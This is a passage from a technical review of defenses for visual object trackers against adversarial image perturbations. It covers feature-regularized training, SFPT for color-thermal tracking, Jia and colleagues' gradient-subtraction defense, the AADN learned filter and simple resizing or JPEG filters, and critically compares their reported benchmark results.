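Training can also keep features stable without an added filter. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) applied this idea to object detectors, which find and label every known kind of object in an image. It used extra training signals to guide the features at an intermediate layer. One of these signals trained the detector to copy the features of a second network. The method outperformed earlier ones on two standard image datasets, but accuracy was still much lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

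Wu, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied feature alignment to trackers in *Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training*. Wu, Yu and Liu had earlier built the AADN filter. They and their colleagues observed that clean and attacked features separate at different convolution scales. Early convolutional layers respond to fine detail in small patches, while deeper ones combine information from larger areas. Their feature regularization loss pulls the clean and attacked features back together.

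A penalty of this general kind, for a tracker with two inputs, can take the form

$$R=\sum_l\Big[d\big(\varphi_l(z+\delta_z),\varphi_l(z)\big)+d\big(\varphi_l(x+\delta_x),\varphi_l(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\varphi_l$ gives the features at layer $l$, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_x$ are the perturbations of the template $z$ and the search region $x$. This is an illustration, and the 2026 method may use a different distance or weighting. Using several layers makes sense for SiamRPN++, which matches features at three depths, since a penalty on the deepest alone could leave the other two comparisons exposed.

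According to the paper's Chinese abstract, the regularization loss also guides the attack during training. The inner step of the min-max problem therefore searches for perturbations that pull clean and attacked features apart, and the outer step adjusts the weights to bring them together. This attack needs no hand-drawn box and does not depend on the design of the output heads, which may help the method carry over to other trackers. However, it can also change features in ways that do not affect the predicted box.

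The penalty alone would be useless, because a network could reduce it to zero by producing the same features for every image. The tracking loss prevents this by requiring features that distinguish the object from its surroundings. Satisfying both may still be hard, since features that ignore small pixel changes can also miss small real differences between the object and a similar one nearby.

Wu and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as limited but give no number in their abstract, so it can't be compared with the losses in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Wu and colleagues also report better transfer between different tracker designs than existing defenses achieve, again without a number in the abstract, and the best performance under adaptive attack.

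"Transfer" probably means something different here than it does for a filter such as AADN, because a different architecture would presumably need its own training run. However, the method avoids the extra computation of preprocessing, which Wu and colleagues list among the main faults of earlier defenses.

### A defense for color and thermal video

Some trackers combine a color camera with a thermal one, which helps at night and in fog. An attacker can perturb either image or both. *Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SFPT, a defense for these trackers.

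The SFPT paper sorts earlier defenses into input filters, adversarial training and changes to the network's architecture. It argues that filters treat distortion as uniform and miss attacks on only one camera, and that a fixed rule for combining the cameras can spread the damage. It also criticizes most defenses for ignoring the order of frames, although SFPT's own modules do not use recent frames either. The three groups overlap, since the paper cites one U-Net filter (a U-Net is a network that shrinks an image and then rebuilds it) as both an input filter and an architectural change, and SFPT combines new modules with adversarial training.

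SFPT adds a text description of the object as a reference that pixel changes should not affect. In training, a vision-language model writes captions of the images, and a text encoder turns the captions and category labels into vectors. A small network learns to produce similar vectors, called prompts, so that the tracker does not have to keep encoding text while it runs. A defense network then uses attention to combine the prompt with the image tokens. The base tracker is DropTrack, a 12-layer transformer.

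Further modules at layers 2, 6 and 12 estimate how badly the features are disturbed. Each turns its estimate $E$ into a weight:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(E-0.5)}}$$

An estimate of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5, and an estimate of 3.5 gives about 0.95. The module uses such weights to balance attention among image tokens against attention to the prompt, and is meant to rely more on the prompt when the disturbance is strong. However, the prompt generator also takes image features as input, so an attack on the pixels can still change the prompt, whereas it could not change a fixed category label.

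For adversarial training, Wang, Liu and colleagues perturb the color images in some pairs and the thermal images in the rest. The procedure resembles Fast-AT. They keep most of DropTrack's original weights frozen.

The next table gives success scores, in percent, on LasHeR and GTOT, two collections of paired color and thermal video. Every perturbation has a strength of 4 levels.

| Perturbation | DropTrack, LasHeR | SFPT, LasHeR | DropTrack, GTOT | SFPT, GTOT |
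|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | not reported | 71.9 | not reported |
| Gaussian noise | 44.1 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.1 |
| FGSM | 52.1 | 54.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| CSA | 54.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 73.1 |
| IoU Attack | 29.5 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 21.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

SFPT beat the base tracker in every row, but PGD still severely reduced its performance. SFPT regained only about a quarter of the points that DropTrack lost to PGD on LasHeR, and about a fifth on GTOT. The paper's claim of performance comparable to clean conditions at 4 levels does not hold for PGD. The CSA result on LasHeR is weak evidence about the defense, because that attack lowered DropTrack's score by only about one point. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not state whether they computed the gradients on DropTrack or on SFPT, so the difficulty of the FGSM and PGD tests is unclear.

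Without a score for SFPT on clean video, it is hard to tell whether its text and added modules increase resistance to attack or improve tracking in general. On GTOT, SFPT scored 75.1 even under Gaussian noise, above DropTrack's 71.9 on clean video. The component tests have the same limitation because they used only perturbed images, at one perturbation level on LasHeR. The full system scored 56.5, a version without text 53.5, and a version with only a U-Net filter 50.1. The undefended tracker scored 50.8 in the same conditions, so the filter alone did not help.

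Another problem is that the paper's main robustness test may have used random noise instead of an optimized attack. The test reports scores for perturbed templates, perturbed search regions and both together. On the three datasets that also appear in the comparison of attacks, all 12 scores for perturbing both images at four levels match the row for Gaussian noise. The noise scores are also strange, because on LasHeR this noise lowered DropTrack's score by 11 points, while FGSM lowered it by only three. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that SFPT runs at a speed similar to the base tracker's but give no frame rate.

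### When only one side changes

A classifier's features only have to lead to the right label, whereas a tracker's template and search features also have to match each other. Let $t$ be the template's feature vector, $a$ the vector at the object's position and $b$ the vector at a similar object nearby. If an attack changes the search features by $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$, the object's lead over the other becomes

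$$t\cdot(a+\Delta_a)-t\cdot(b+\Delta_b)=(t\cdot a-t\cdot b)+t\cdot(\Delta_a-\Delta_b)$$

Suppose all three original vectors have length 1, the object scores 0.9 and the similar object scores 0.7. A change of length 0.11 at each position is enough to reverse the order, to 0.79 and 0.81, if the object's change points opposite to the template's vector and the similar object's change points along it. A change four times as long at right angles to the template's vector would alter neither score. A defense could therefore remove three quarters of the feature error, and the tracker could still lose the object if the remaining quarter pointed in the harmful direction.

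Existing attacks exploit the tracker's comparison of template and search features. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient universal shuffle attack for visual object tracking*, train a perturbation with a loss that lowers the cosine similarity between clean and attacked search features, channel by channel. The loss also lowers the scores of all candidate positions while the template stays clean. In a targeted attack, Liang and colleagues move the template's features toward those of an area on the path they want the tracker to follow, so that the area resembles the altered template even if it contains only background.

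SFPT's main test gives some evidence on one-sided changes, though it may have used random noise. On all four collections and at both strengths, DropTrack's success score with both images perturbed was within two points of its score with only one perturbed. This fits the idea that the mismatch causes much of the harm, since similar changes to both sets of features can partly cancel in the comparison. SFPT was about equally robust in all three cases. On LasHeR at 4 levels, it scored 56.2 with a perturbed search region and 55.0 with a perturbed template or with both. An optimized attack can choose two perturbations that reinforce each other, so their effects may not cancel in the same way.

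A feature filter that smooths only the search features may also stop them from matching the unfiltered template on clean video. Running both images through the same layers reduces this risk but may not remove it for the blocks of Xie and colleagues, which average over the whole image. The search region contains much more background than the template, and sometimes similar objects, so the same patch of the object could have different features after filtering in each image.

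*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a filter for a system that detects defects by comparing an image's features with stored features of normal examples. The filter learns to turn perturbed features into clean ones by training on copies of the normal images altered by PGD or Gaussian noise, and it is applied just before the comparison. A tracker could filter its search features in the same way, but if an attacker has already changed the template, even perfectly restored search features will be compared with the wrong target.

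Training could instead penalize changes in the tracker's score map, which depends on both images. This would target the harmful direction in the example above and ignore feature changes that don't affect the scores. The closest evidence comes from Liao and colleagues' classifier tests, where training the denoiser on class scores did slightly better than training it on features.

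## Subtracting a perturbation estimated from gradients

An attacker uses the gradient of a tracker's loss to weaken its response to the object, and a defender can follow the same gradient in the opposite direction to strengthen that response. Jia and colleagues built both methods in 2020. Their attack, RTAA, changes the search region in small steps, and their defense runs nearly the same loop with the sign reversed. The defense cleans the input without changing the tracker's weights, so it needs no training or second network, but it must compute the tracker's gradients several times per frame. Jia and colleagues extended the tests to five trackers in 2024.

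### Labels from the last predicted box

RTAA and the defense both label candidate positions by their overlap with the tracker's last predicted box. Candidates with enough overlap count as object, and the rest as background. These labels, $p_c$, are treated as correct, but they are correct only if the last box was correct. The false labels $p_c^*$ swap object and background. For the regression head, the correct label $p_r$ describes the last box, and the false label $p_r^*$ describes a copy of that box shifted by a random distance and rescaled by a random factor.

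The loss subtracts the error measured against the false labels from the error measured against the correct ones:

$$L_{adv}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\{\big[L_c(I_n,p_c)-L_c(I_n,p_c^*)\big]+\lambda\big[L_r(I_n,p_r)-L_r(I_n,p_r^*)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $I_n$ is one of $N$ candidates, $L_c$ and $L_r$ are the classification and regression losses, and $\lambda$ weights the second against the first.

The classification part is simple when the tracker uses cross-entropy, as SiamCAR and TransT do. If the tracker gives a candidate labeled as object a probability $q$ of being the object, the loss is $-\log q$ under the correct label and $-\log(1-q)$ under the false one. The difference is $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is $-2.2$ when $q$ is 0.9 and $+2.2$ when $q$ is 0.1. It is low when the tracker's predictions match the last box and high when they have shifted to match the false labels.

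Minimizing this loss brings the predictions close to the correct labels, not the false ones as both papers state. The published attack correctly raises the loss, so the mistake is only in the wording.

### Opposite steps

Let $R_m$ be the gradient of $L_{adv}$ with respect to the search region $I_m$ after $m-1$ steps. The attack and the defense compare as follows.

| | Attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|
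| One step | $I_{m+1}=I_m+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(R_m)$ | $I_{m+1}=I_m-\mathrm{clip}_{[-\hat\alpha,\hat\alpha]}(\beta R_m)$ |
| Start of frame $t$ | $I_1^t+(I_M^{t-1}-I_1^{t-1})$ | $I_1^t+\gamma\,(I_M^{t-1}-I_1^{t-1})$ |
| Largest change to a pixel value | 10 levels | 5 levels |

The attack divides its limit $\varepsilon$ evenly among its $M$ steps, so each step has size $\alpha=\varepsilon/M$. With ten steps and a limit of 10 levels, each step moves every pixel value by one level. The defense multiplies the gradient by a weight $\beta$ and clips only the values beyond $\hat\alpha$, so pixels with small gradients change less than pixels with large ones.

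Before taking its first step on a new search region, the attack adds the whole perturbation from the previous frame. The defense also adds its correction from the previous frame, scaled by $\gamma$. This is reasonable because the object stays in roughly the same place from one search region to the next. In the 2024 tests, this reuse strengthened the attack more than the defense.

Jia and colleagues also tested the attack and the defense with and without the sign function. Removing it made no clear difference to the attack but improved the defense. A likely reason is that most of the roughly 195,000 values in a search region barely affect the loss. A sign step changes all of them by the full amount, which distorts the image for little benefit.

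Both loops compute gradients for the search region only. The defense therefore cannot repair a template that someone has perturbed.

### An example with three pixels

Suppose the search region has only three pixel values and the tracker scores the object's position as

$$s=0.5x_1-0.3x_2+0.2x_3$$

If the last box was on the object, raising $L_{adv}$ means lowering $s$. The attack lowers $x_1$ and $x_3$ and raises $x_2$, each by 10 levels, so the score falls by $5+3+2=10$.

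The defense moves the same pixels the other way, by at most 5 levels each. It can raise the score by at most $2.5+1.5+1=5$, half of the drop the attack caused, and only if all three pixels reach the limit. If $\beta$ is just large enough to move $x_1$ by 5 levels, the other two move by 3 and 2, and the score rises by 3.8.

A higher limit would allow a larger correction but would also make the defense change unattacked frames more. Jia and colleagues varied the limit for the attack but do not describe varying it for the defense.

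The example also raises doubt about whether the defense estimates the attacker's perturbation at all. If the clean score was 12, the attack lowers it to 2 and the defense raises it to 7. Applied to the clean image, the same defense raises the score from 12 to 17. The defense changes both images identically because the gradient of a linear score does not depend on the pixels. It subtracts a change that would have lowered the score of the last box, whether or not anyone made that change.

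A deep network's gradient depends on the image, so a correction computed from it may carry some information about the attack. But Jia and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that the defense's gradients are inconsistent with the attack's. They argue that subtracting the defense's gradients still reduces the harm.

### When the last box is wrong

The defense assumes the last predicted box is correct, so it should make tracking worse when that box is wrong, though neither paper tests this.

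In the same example, let $s$ now be the object's lead over a similar object nearby, and suppose the lead is 4 on clean video. If the last box was on the object, the defense raises the lead to as much as 9. If the last box was on the similar object, the labels swap and every step reverses direction. The lead can then fall to $-1$, and the tracker stays on the wrong object even if the attack has stopped, whereas without the defense it would have returned to the right one. Part of this harmful correction also carries over to the next frame.

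Small errors should matter much less, because a box that is a few pixels off still overlaps mostly the same candidates, so few labels change. The danger is greatest after a jump to another object or a long drift. Trackers that update themselves while running, such as RT-MDNet and DiMP, may be more exposed, because a wrong box would affect both the defense and the samples they learn from.

The attack has the same weakness. Once it has moved the box off the object, it treats the wrong position as correct and pushes the tracker away from that position. If the object is still inside the search region, this could help the tracker find it again.

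A companion defense also relies on the previous frame's box. In slides about this work, Ma, a co-author of both papers, describes an "IoU defense" that tries four image filters on each frame and keeps the one that gives the highest overlap with that box. If the box is wrong, the defense will favor the filter that keeps the tracker closest to it.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) make a related argument about image classifiers in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. One defense they examined, anti-adversaries, takes the classifier's prediction as a label and uses gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in it. They point out that this does not change the decision, so it offers no fundamental gain in robustness.

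The tracking defense has an advantage over the classifier defense only if the last box was right. Its label comes from an earlier frame, so it can then reverse the decision even when the attack has changed the tracker's response in the current frame.

Researchers could test this directly by moving the box onto a nearby object for one frame of clean video, then comparing how often the tracker returns to the target with and without the defense.

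### Results on five trackers

The five trackers in the 2024 tests differ widely in design. SiamCAR is a Siamese tracker like SiamRPN++, but it predicts boxes without preset shapes. RT-MDNet classifies candidate patches as object or background and has no regression loss, so both methods drop that term. DiMP learns to separate the object from its background while it runs, and TransT uses attention. Each cell below gives the score on clean video, under RTAA, and under RTAA with the defense. The defended LaSOT scores are calculated from the percentages of clean performance that Jia and colleagues report.

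| Tracker | Success, OTB100 | Success, LaSOT | EAO, VOT2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 → 0.038 → 0.413 | 0.494 → 0.038 → 0.401 | 0.415 → 0.082 → 0.209 |
| SiamCAR | 0.697 → 0.126 → 0.353 | 0.516 → 0.163 → 0.282 | 0.354 → 0.104 → 0.136 |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 → 0.131 → 0.420 | 0.325 → 0.113 → 0.179 | 0.176 → 0.076 → 0.110 |
| DiMP | 0.686 → 0.064 → 0.397 | 0.560 → 0.131 → 0.307 | 0.412 → 0.089 → 0.203 |
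| TransT | 0.689 → 0.164 → 0.384 | 0.654 → 0.148 → 0.316 | 0.287 → 0.090 → 0.121 |

The defense helped every tracker on every benchmark. On OTB100, it recovered between 40% and 57% of the success score lost to the attack, and SiamRPN++ did better with it than with adversarial training, blurring or color jittering. On VOT2018, it recovered between 13% and 38% of the lost EAO, with SiamCAR and TransT benefiting least.

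The defended trackers still often lost the object. On VOT2018, the failure rate of SiamRPN++ rose from 0.234 to 1.681 under attack and fell to 0.632 with the defense, nearly three times the clean rate. The defended trackers kept 51–73% of their clean EAO on VOT2019 and 40–61% on VOT2016.

Jia and colleagues also measured how random noise affects the undefended trackers. A defense that removed everything that makes the perturbation worse than noise would leave something no more harmful than noise. The defense fell short of this in all 15 combinations of tracker and VOT edition, with lower EAO under attack with the defense than under random noise without it.

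The LaSOT scores are indirect evidence about the problem of wrong boxes. If the defense often locked the tracker onto mistakes, it should do worse on LaSOT's long videos than on OTB100. RT-MDNet, DiMP and TransT did keep a smaller share of their clean score on LaSOT, but SiamCAR kept slightly more, and SiamRPN++ kept 81% on LaSOT compared with 59% on OTB100. These mixed results give no sign that wrong boxes dominate in long videos, though they do not rule the problem out.

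### Gains on clean video

Most defenses lower accuracy on unattacked video, but this one slightly raised it in the 2024 tests. EAO increased by 0.003 to 0.021 in 14 of the 15 VOT combinations. The exception was SiamRPN++ on VOT2018, where EAO fell from 0.415 to 0.413. Failure rates fell in all 15. Jia and colleagues also report slightly higher success scores for all five trackers on OTB100.

They attribute the gains to the defense removing noise from the camera and digital storage, which they call naturally occurring perturbations. The example with three pixels suggests another explanation. On clean video the last box is usually right, so pushing the tracker toward it discourages sudden jumps to other objects. That would lower the failure rate even if the frames contained no noise. The tests do not distinguish between the two explanations.

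The OTB100 results in the 2020 paper need more caution because its text seems to mix two kinds of score. It reports a success score of 0.655 for DaSiamRPN on clean video and 0.721 under attack with the defense, which would mean that the tracker did better under attack than on clean video. It also reports small gains in success on clean video, with DaSiamRPN rising from 0.880 to 0.886 and RT-MDNet from 0.876 to 0.883, but these values are far too high for success scores on this benchmark.

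The results table that Jia and colleagues published with their code clears up part of this. It lists RT-MDNet's precision as 0.876 and 0.883, while the tracker's success score rose only from 0.643 to 0.644. DaSiamRPN's scores on clean video did not change, with success at 0.658 and precision at 0.886.

The restored scores in the paper's text differ from those in its table, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. For the attacked DaSiamRPN with the defense, the text gives 0.721, while the table gives a success score of 0.473 and a precision of 0.639. For RT-MDNet, the text gives 0.653, while the table gives 0.420 and 0.589. The table is the safer source because the 2024 paper repeats the 0.420. By the table's figures, the defense recovered about 70% of DaSiamRPN's lost success score.

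The 2020 paper and the table with the code also differ on DaSiamRPN's clean EAO on VOT2016. In the paper, the defense lowers it from 0.439 to 0.418. In the table, the two numbers are swapped, so the defense raises it.

### Other attacks and an outside test

In 2024, Jia and colleagues tested the defense against three other attacks on SiamRPN++. On OTB100, it raised the success score from 0.346 to 0.413 under CSA, from 0.473 to 0.620 under SPARK, and from 0.499 to 0.538 under the IoU Attack.

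They conclude that the defense works well against gradient-based attacks and less well against the IoU Attack, which uses only the tracker's boxes. The CSA result does not fit this conclusion well, because CSA trains its generator with gradients, yet the defense recovered only 19% of the success score lost to it, about the same as the 20% under the IoU Attack. The defense recovered 66% under SPARK, whose method is closer to RTAA's.

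Chen and colleagues tested the defense separately, using the released code, and got much worse results. The table shows precision on OTB100, in percent, without and with the defense for both sets of tests.

| Attack on SiamRPN++ | Jia and colleagues (2024) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RTAA | 3.3 → 53.5 | 32.7 → 76.5 |
| SPARK | 57.5 → 75.2 | 69.8 → 60.6 |
| CSA | 48.9 → 58.8 | 47.2 → 31.6 |
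| IoU Attack | 64.4 → 72.4 | 75.9 → 56.1 |

Both teams found a large benefit against RTAA, though the attack was much weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The teams got opposite results for the other three attacks. Chen and colleagues ran these attacks on four benchmarks, and the defense lowered the score in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was SPARK on UAV123, where precision rose from 40.8% to 47.2%.

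They also found that the defense made tracking much worse on clean video. Precision fell from 91.4% to 72.0% on OTB100 and from 79.5% to 65.2% on UAV123. EAO on VOT2019 fell from 0.277 to 0.197, whereas Jia and colleagues had measured a rise from 0.287 to 0.294 for the same tracker and benchmark.

Parameter settings may explain much of the disagreement. Jia and colleagues say they chose different parameter values for different attacks, and they list having to set weights by hand for each tracker as a limitation. Their released code is for DaSiamRPN, so Chen and colleagues may have run SiamRPN++ with values chosen for another tracker. Chen and colleagues had little reason to tune a rival method, as with their adversarially trained baselines.

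With the defense on, SiamRPN++ had higher precision under RTAA than on clean video, 76.5% compared with 72.0% on OTB100 and 71.8% compared with 65.2% on UAV123. This is consistent with a correction that was too strong. The attack and the defense push the image in opposite directions, so an excessive correction would do more damage when there is no attack to offset it. On VOT2019, however, the defended tracker did better on clean video, so this can be only part of the explanation.

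The tuning matters because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. Results obtained with values chosen for each attack show the method's best performance, but a tracker in use would have to use one set of values for every frame, attacked or not.

### Speed

Jia and colleagues do not report the defense's speed. Their attack, which uses the same kind of loop, ran at 1.8 frames per second on OTB100, compared with 75.3 for SiamRPN++ alone. Each step of the loop needs a forward and a backward pass through the tracker, while ordinary tracking needs only one forward pass per frame.

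Chen and colleagues measured 215 milliseconds per frame for the defense, the same as for the attack. Tracking takes another 16 milliseconds, so the defended tracker can process about four frames per second. A camera recording 30 frames per second would deliver roughly seven frames in the time the tracker needs for one. If the tracker skipped the other six, the object would move further between predictions, and the last box would be a poorer guide to the object's current position.

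Defenses that optimize during use are often slow. The nine image-classifier defenses that Croce and colleagues examined took between 2 and 518 times as long as the classifier alone.

### Corrections that need no previous box

More recent work on image models uses gradient steps without any label. *CLIP*, a model that matches images with text, turns each image into a vector called an embedding. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) starts from the embedding $f(x)$ of the image it receives and looks for a small change $\delta$ that moves the embedding as far away as possible:

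$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2$$

If an attack has put the embedding in the wrong place, moving it away from there may help. A limit of 4 levels was enough to improve CLIP's robustness significantly. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) applies this idea to several views of the image at once and guides each view toward a more reliable embedding.

A tracker using this approach would not depend on its last box, so it would not reinforce a wrong one. But it would also lose the information that makes Jia and colleagues' method work when the last box is right. A classifier can tolerate a fairly large change in its embedding as long as the label stays the same, whereas a tracker needs features precise enough to place the edges of a box.

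*ATAC* (2025), another defense for CLIP, alters copies of the image, measures how each alteration shifts the embedding, and applies its correction only if the shifts point in similar directions. This check may be easier to adapt to trackers. It could leave most clean frames untouched, which would reduce the average computing time and the risk of damaging those frames.

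## A filter placed in front of the tracker

The gradient-based correction of Jia and colleagues is slow because it computes a new change for every frame, using several forward and backward passes through the tracker. A filter applies the same operation to every image, so one pass is enough. The operation can be fixed, such as blurring, or a neural network can learn it. Either way, the filter also alters unattacked frames.

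### Blurring, resizing and compression

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 along a single row, the blur completely removes a perturbation that alternately adds and subtracts 10 levels from pixel to pixel, because $\tfrac14(-10)+\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac14(-10)=0$. It barely changes a perturbation that adds 10 levels to every pixel in a wide patch. Blurring therefore works best against finely patterned perturbations. It also removes detail from the object, turning a sharp edge between values of 50 and 150 into a ramp of 50, 75, 125 and 150.

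In the 2024 tests by Jia and colleagues, the RTAA attack lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 to 0.038. Gaussian blur raised it to 0.340, about half the clean score of 0.695. Color jittering, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, raised it only to 0.183. The gain may be smaller because jittering changes neighboring pixels in much the same way and so does not average out a fine pattern. The paper does not report the strength of the blur or the score of either filter on clean video, so it is unknown how much the filters lower the score when there is no attack.

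Chen and colleagues measured the loss of precision caused by two other fixed filters, again on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++. One shrinks the image to a fraction of its width and height and then enlarges it again, which discards fine detail. The other saves the image as a JPEG, which stores fine detail less exactly to reduce file size. The table gives precision on OTB100 in percent for some of the settings they tried.

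| Filter | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| Resizing, 0.9 | 86.5 | 49.3 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 83.9 |
| Resizing, 0.6 | 85.4 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Resizing, 0.3 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| Resizing, 0.1 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 72.2 |
| JPEG, quality 98 | 90.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 49.0 | 78.1 |
| JPEG, quality 94 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 76.5 | 51.8 | 83.6 |
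| JPEG, quality 90 | 90.1 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 58.7 | 85.9 |

Resizing worked surprisingly well for such a crude method. At a ratio of 0.6, it beat all three of the paper's adversarially trained versions of the same tracker, on clean video and under all four attacks. The paper describes resizing as having limited effect on RTAA, but that is based on a ratio of 0.9, where precision was 49.3%. At 0.2, precision under RTAA was 80.3%, compared with 80.8% on clean video. RTAA was unusually weak in these tests, so resizing might be less effective against the attack at full strength.

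The best ratio depends on the attack. Defending against RTAA required heavy shrinking, while protection against the IoU Attack was best at 0.9 and had disappeared by 0.3. A deployed tracker would need one ratio for all video. Small differences between settings probably mean little, since at 0.7 the tracker scored higher under SPARK (88.1%) than on clean video (85.9%).

Shrinking the search region to a ratio of 0.9, the mildest setting, lowered clean performance by 4.9 points, and shrinking it further to 0.5 lowered it by only another 1.2. Lost detail alone should have a more gradual effect. Another possible cause is a mismatch between a filtered search region and an unfiltered template, but Chen and colleagues do not state whether they also resized the template.

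JPEG compression did much less harm, lowering the score on clean video by 1.3 points at quality 90. At that setting it doubled precision under RTAA but did little against CSA or the IoU Attack. Precision under RTAA and CSA was still rising when the tests stopped at quality 90, so stronger compression might protect better.

Simple filters also give uneven protection to multi-object trackers, which follow everyone in a scene at once. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu et al., 2026) tested color jitter, Gaussian noise and smoothing on five of these trackers, using a score that combines how well a tracker finds objects and how well it keeps their identities. MOTR gained at most 1.3 points under either of two attacks. Under one of those attacks, MeMOTR recovered from 41.4 to about 63, close to its score of 67.4 without an attack.

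### How AADN learns to filter

A fixed filter removes fine detail whether or not the tracker needs it. Wu and colleagues instead trained a network, AADN, to find changes that help the tracker. It consists of two U-Nets, one for the template and one for the search region. Each takes an image patch and outputs a patch of the same size, which goes to the tracker. Wu and colleagues trained the two separately, so a user can install either or both.

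The tracker, SiamRPN++, keeps its weights throughout. Only the weights $\theta$ of the filter $D_\theta$ change. The training loss is the tracker's own, with equal weight on its two heads:

$$L=L_{cls}+L_{reg}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of the classification scores. The second is the smooth L1 loss, summed over the four numbers that describe the box. This loss grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few very bad boxes do not dominate training.

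This loss does not compare the filtered image with the clean original, so the filter can change the pixels in any way that leads the tracker to the right box. Liao and colleagues likewise did not require their score-trained denoiser to reproduce the clean image.

Each training step for the search filter has two forward passes. For a clean template $z$, a clean search region $x$ and the true labels $y$, the first pass uses a random perturbation $\delta^g$ and leads to an adversarial one:

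$$\delta^g\sim U(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad \delta^{adv}=\delta^g+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x L\big(f(z,D_\theta(x+\delta^g)),y\big)\Big)$$

In the first pass, the perturbed search region goes through the filter and then, together with the template, through the tracker $f$. Backpropagating the loss through both networks to the pixels gives the direction of the attack. In the second pass, $x+\delta^{adv}$ goes through the same two networks, and the optimizer adjusts the filter's parameters $\theta$ to lower the new loss. This applies the single-step method of Fast-AT to a filter instead of the tracker.

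Because the gradient passes through the filter, every training perturbation takes the filter's current behavior into account. The training attack uses only one step, though, and Wu and colleagues found that CSA and DFA did more damage after being retrained against the tracker and filter together.

The perturbation limit is $\varepsilon=2.5$ levels out of 255, but the paper is inconsistent about what it limits. Its formula for the min-max problem requires $\|\delta\|_2<\varepsilon$, which caps the length of the whole perturbation, treated as one long vector. The training step uses the sign of the gradient, which moves every pixel value by the full 2.5 levels. A search region of 255 by 255 pixels in three colors has 195,075 values, so a change of 2.5 levels to each has a length of

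$$2.5\times\sqrt{195{,}075}\approx 1{,}104$$

levels, about 440 times the stated limit. The procedure makes sense only if $\varepsilon$ applies to each pixel value separately, and even then only loosely, because it leaves out the final clipping. (The paper also calls the random start Gaussian noise, although the procedure draws it uniformly.)

Wu and colleagues tested AADN in the white-box setting against CSA and DFA, which both rely on a generator trained in advance. They did not test it against RTAA or SPARK, the two attacks that compute fresh gradients for each frame.

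Training on the sum of the two losses worked slightly better than training on either alone. Wu and colleagues did not train a filter only on random noise, so their experiment does not show how much the adversarial step contributes.

### Protection under three attacks

The attacks in the tests below target SiamRPN++ and do not account for the filter. Each cell gives the score under attack, first without AADN and then with it. The LaSOT and OTB100 scores are success scores.

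| Attack and attacked image | OTB100 | EAO, VOT2018 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, template | 0.527 → 0.665 | 0.123 → 0.279 | 0.393 → 0.489 |
| CSA, search region | 0.349 → 0.561 | 0.069 → 0.154 | 0.180 → 0.359 |
| CSA, both | 0.324 → 0.559 | 0.073 → 0.140 | 0.168 → 0.337 |
| DFA, template | 0.467 → 0.612 | 0.139 → 0.288 | 0.369 → 0.477 |
| DFA, search region | 0.336 → 0.560 | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.161 → 0.338 |
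| DFA, both | 0.355 → 0.555 | 0.070 → 0.131 | 0.170 → 0.357 |
| IoU Attack, search region | 0.499 → 0.618 | 0.129 → 0.265 | 0.334 → 0.386 |

AADN helped in all 21 cases. When CSA attacked the search region, the filter recovered 61% of the lost success score on OTB100 and 57% on LaSOT. On VOT2018 it recovered only about 30% of the lost EAO, so the tracker still often lost the object. On the long LaSOT videos, the filter did worst against the IoU Attack, recovering about a third of the loss.

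Recovery was best when the attack perturbed only the template. Under a template-only CSA attack, the filter brought the LaSOT score back to 0.489, just short of the clean 0.496. These attacks also do the least damage without the filter.

In each test, the filter processed the image that the attack had perturbed. The results for the template filter therefore don't show how the tracker performs under attacks on the search region, which that filter does not process. A defender who does not know which image an attacker will perturb needs at least the search filter.

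Some of the underlying numbers look misplaced. Wu and colleagues highlight the template filter's result under CSA on VOT2018, where it reduced the failure rate by 79%, from 2.145 to 0.440. But the undefended tracker has both a higher failure rate with a perturbed template than with a perturbed search region (2.145 against 1.147) and a higher EAO (0.123 against 0.069). More failures normally mean a lower EAO, so the two undefended failure rates may have been swapped. If so, each filter reduced failures by around 60%. The normalized precision and success labels may also have been swapped in the DFA results on LaSOT, because normalized precision is lower than success in all three undefended rows, whereas it is higher under the other attacks.

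Wu and colleagues present AADN as the first research on defending trackers, although Jia and colleagues published a gradient-based defense four years earlier. Wu and colleagues do not compare AADN with that defense or with any fixed filter. A rough comparison is possible because all three papers report results for SiamRPN++ on OTB100. The table gives precision in percent, without and with each defense.

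| Defense | Clean | CSA | IoU Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AADN, search filter | 90.5 → 84.7 | 49.1 → 76.6 | 64.4 → 82.4 |
| Gradient subtraction | not reported | 48.9 → 58.8 | 64.4 → 72.4 |
| Resizing, 0.6 | 91.4 → 85.4 | 47.2 → 86.0 | 75.9 → 79.0 |
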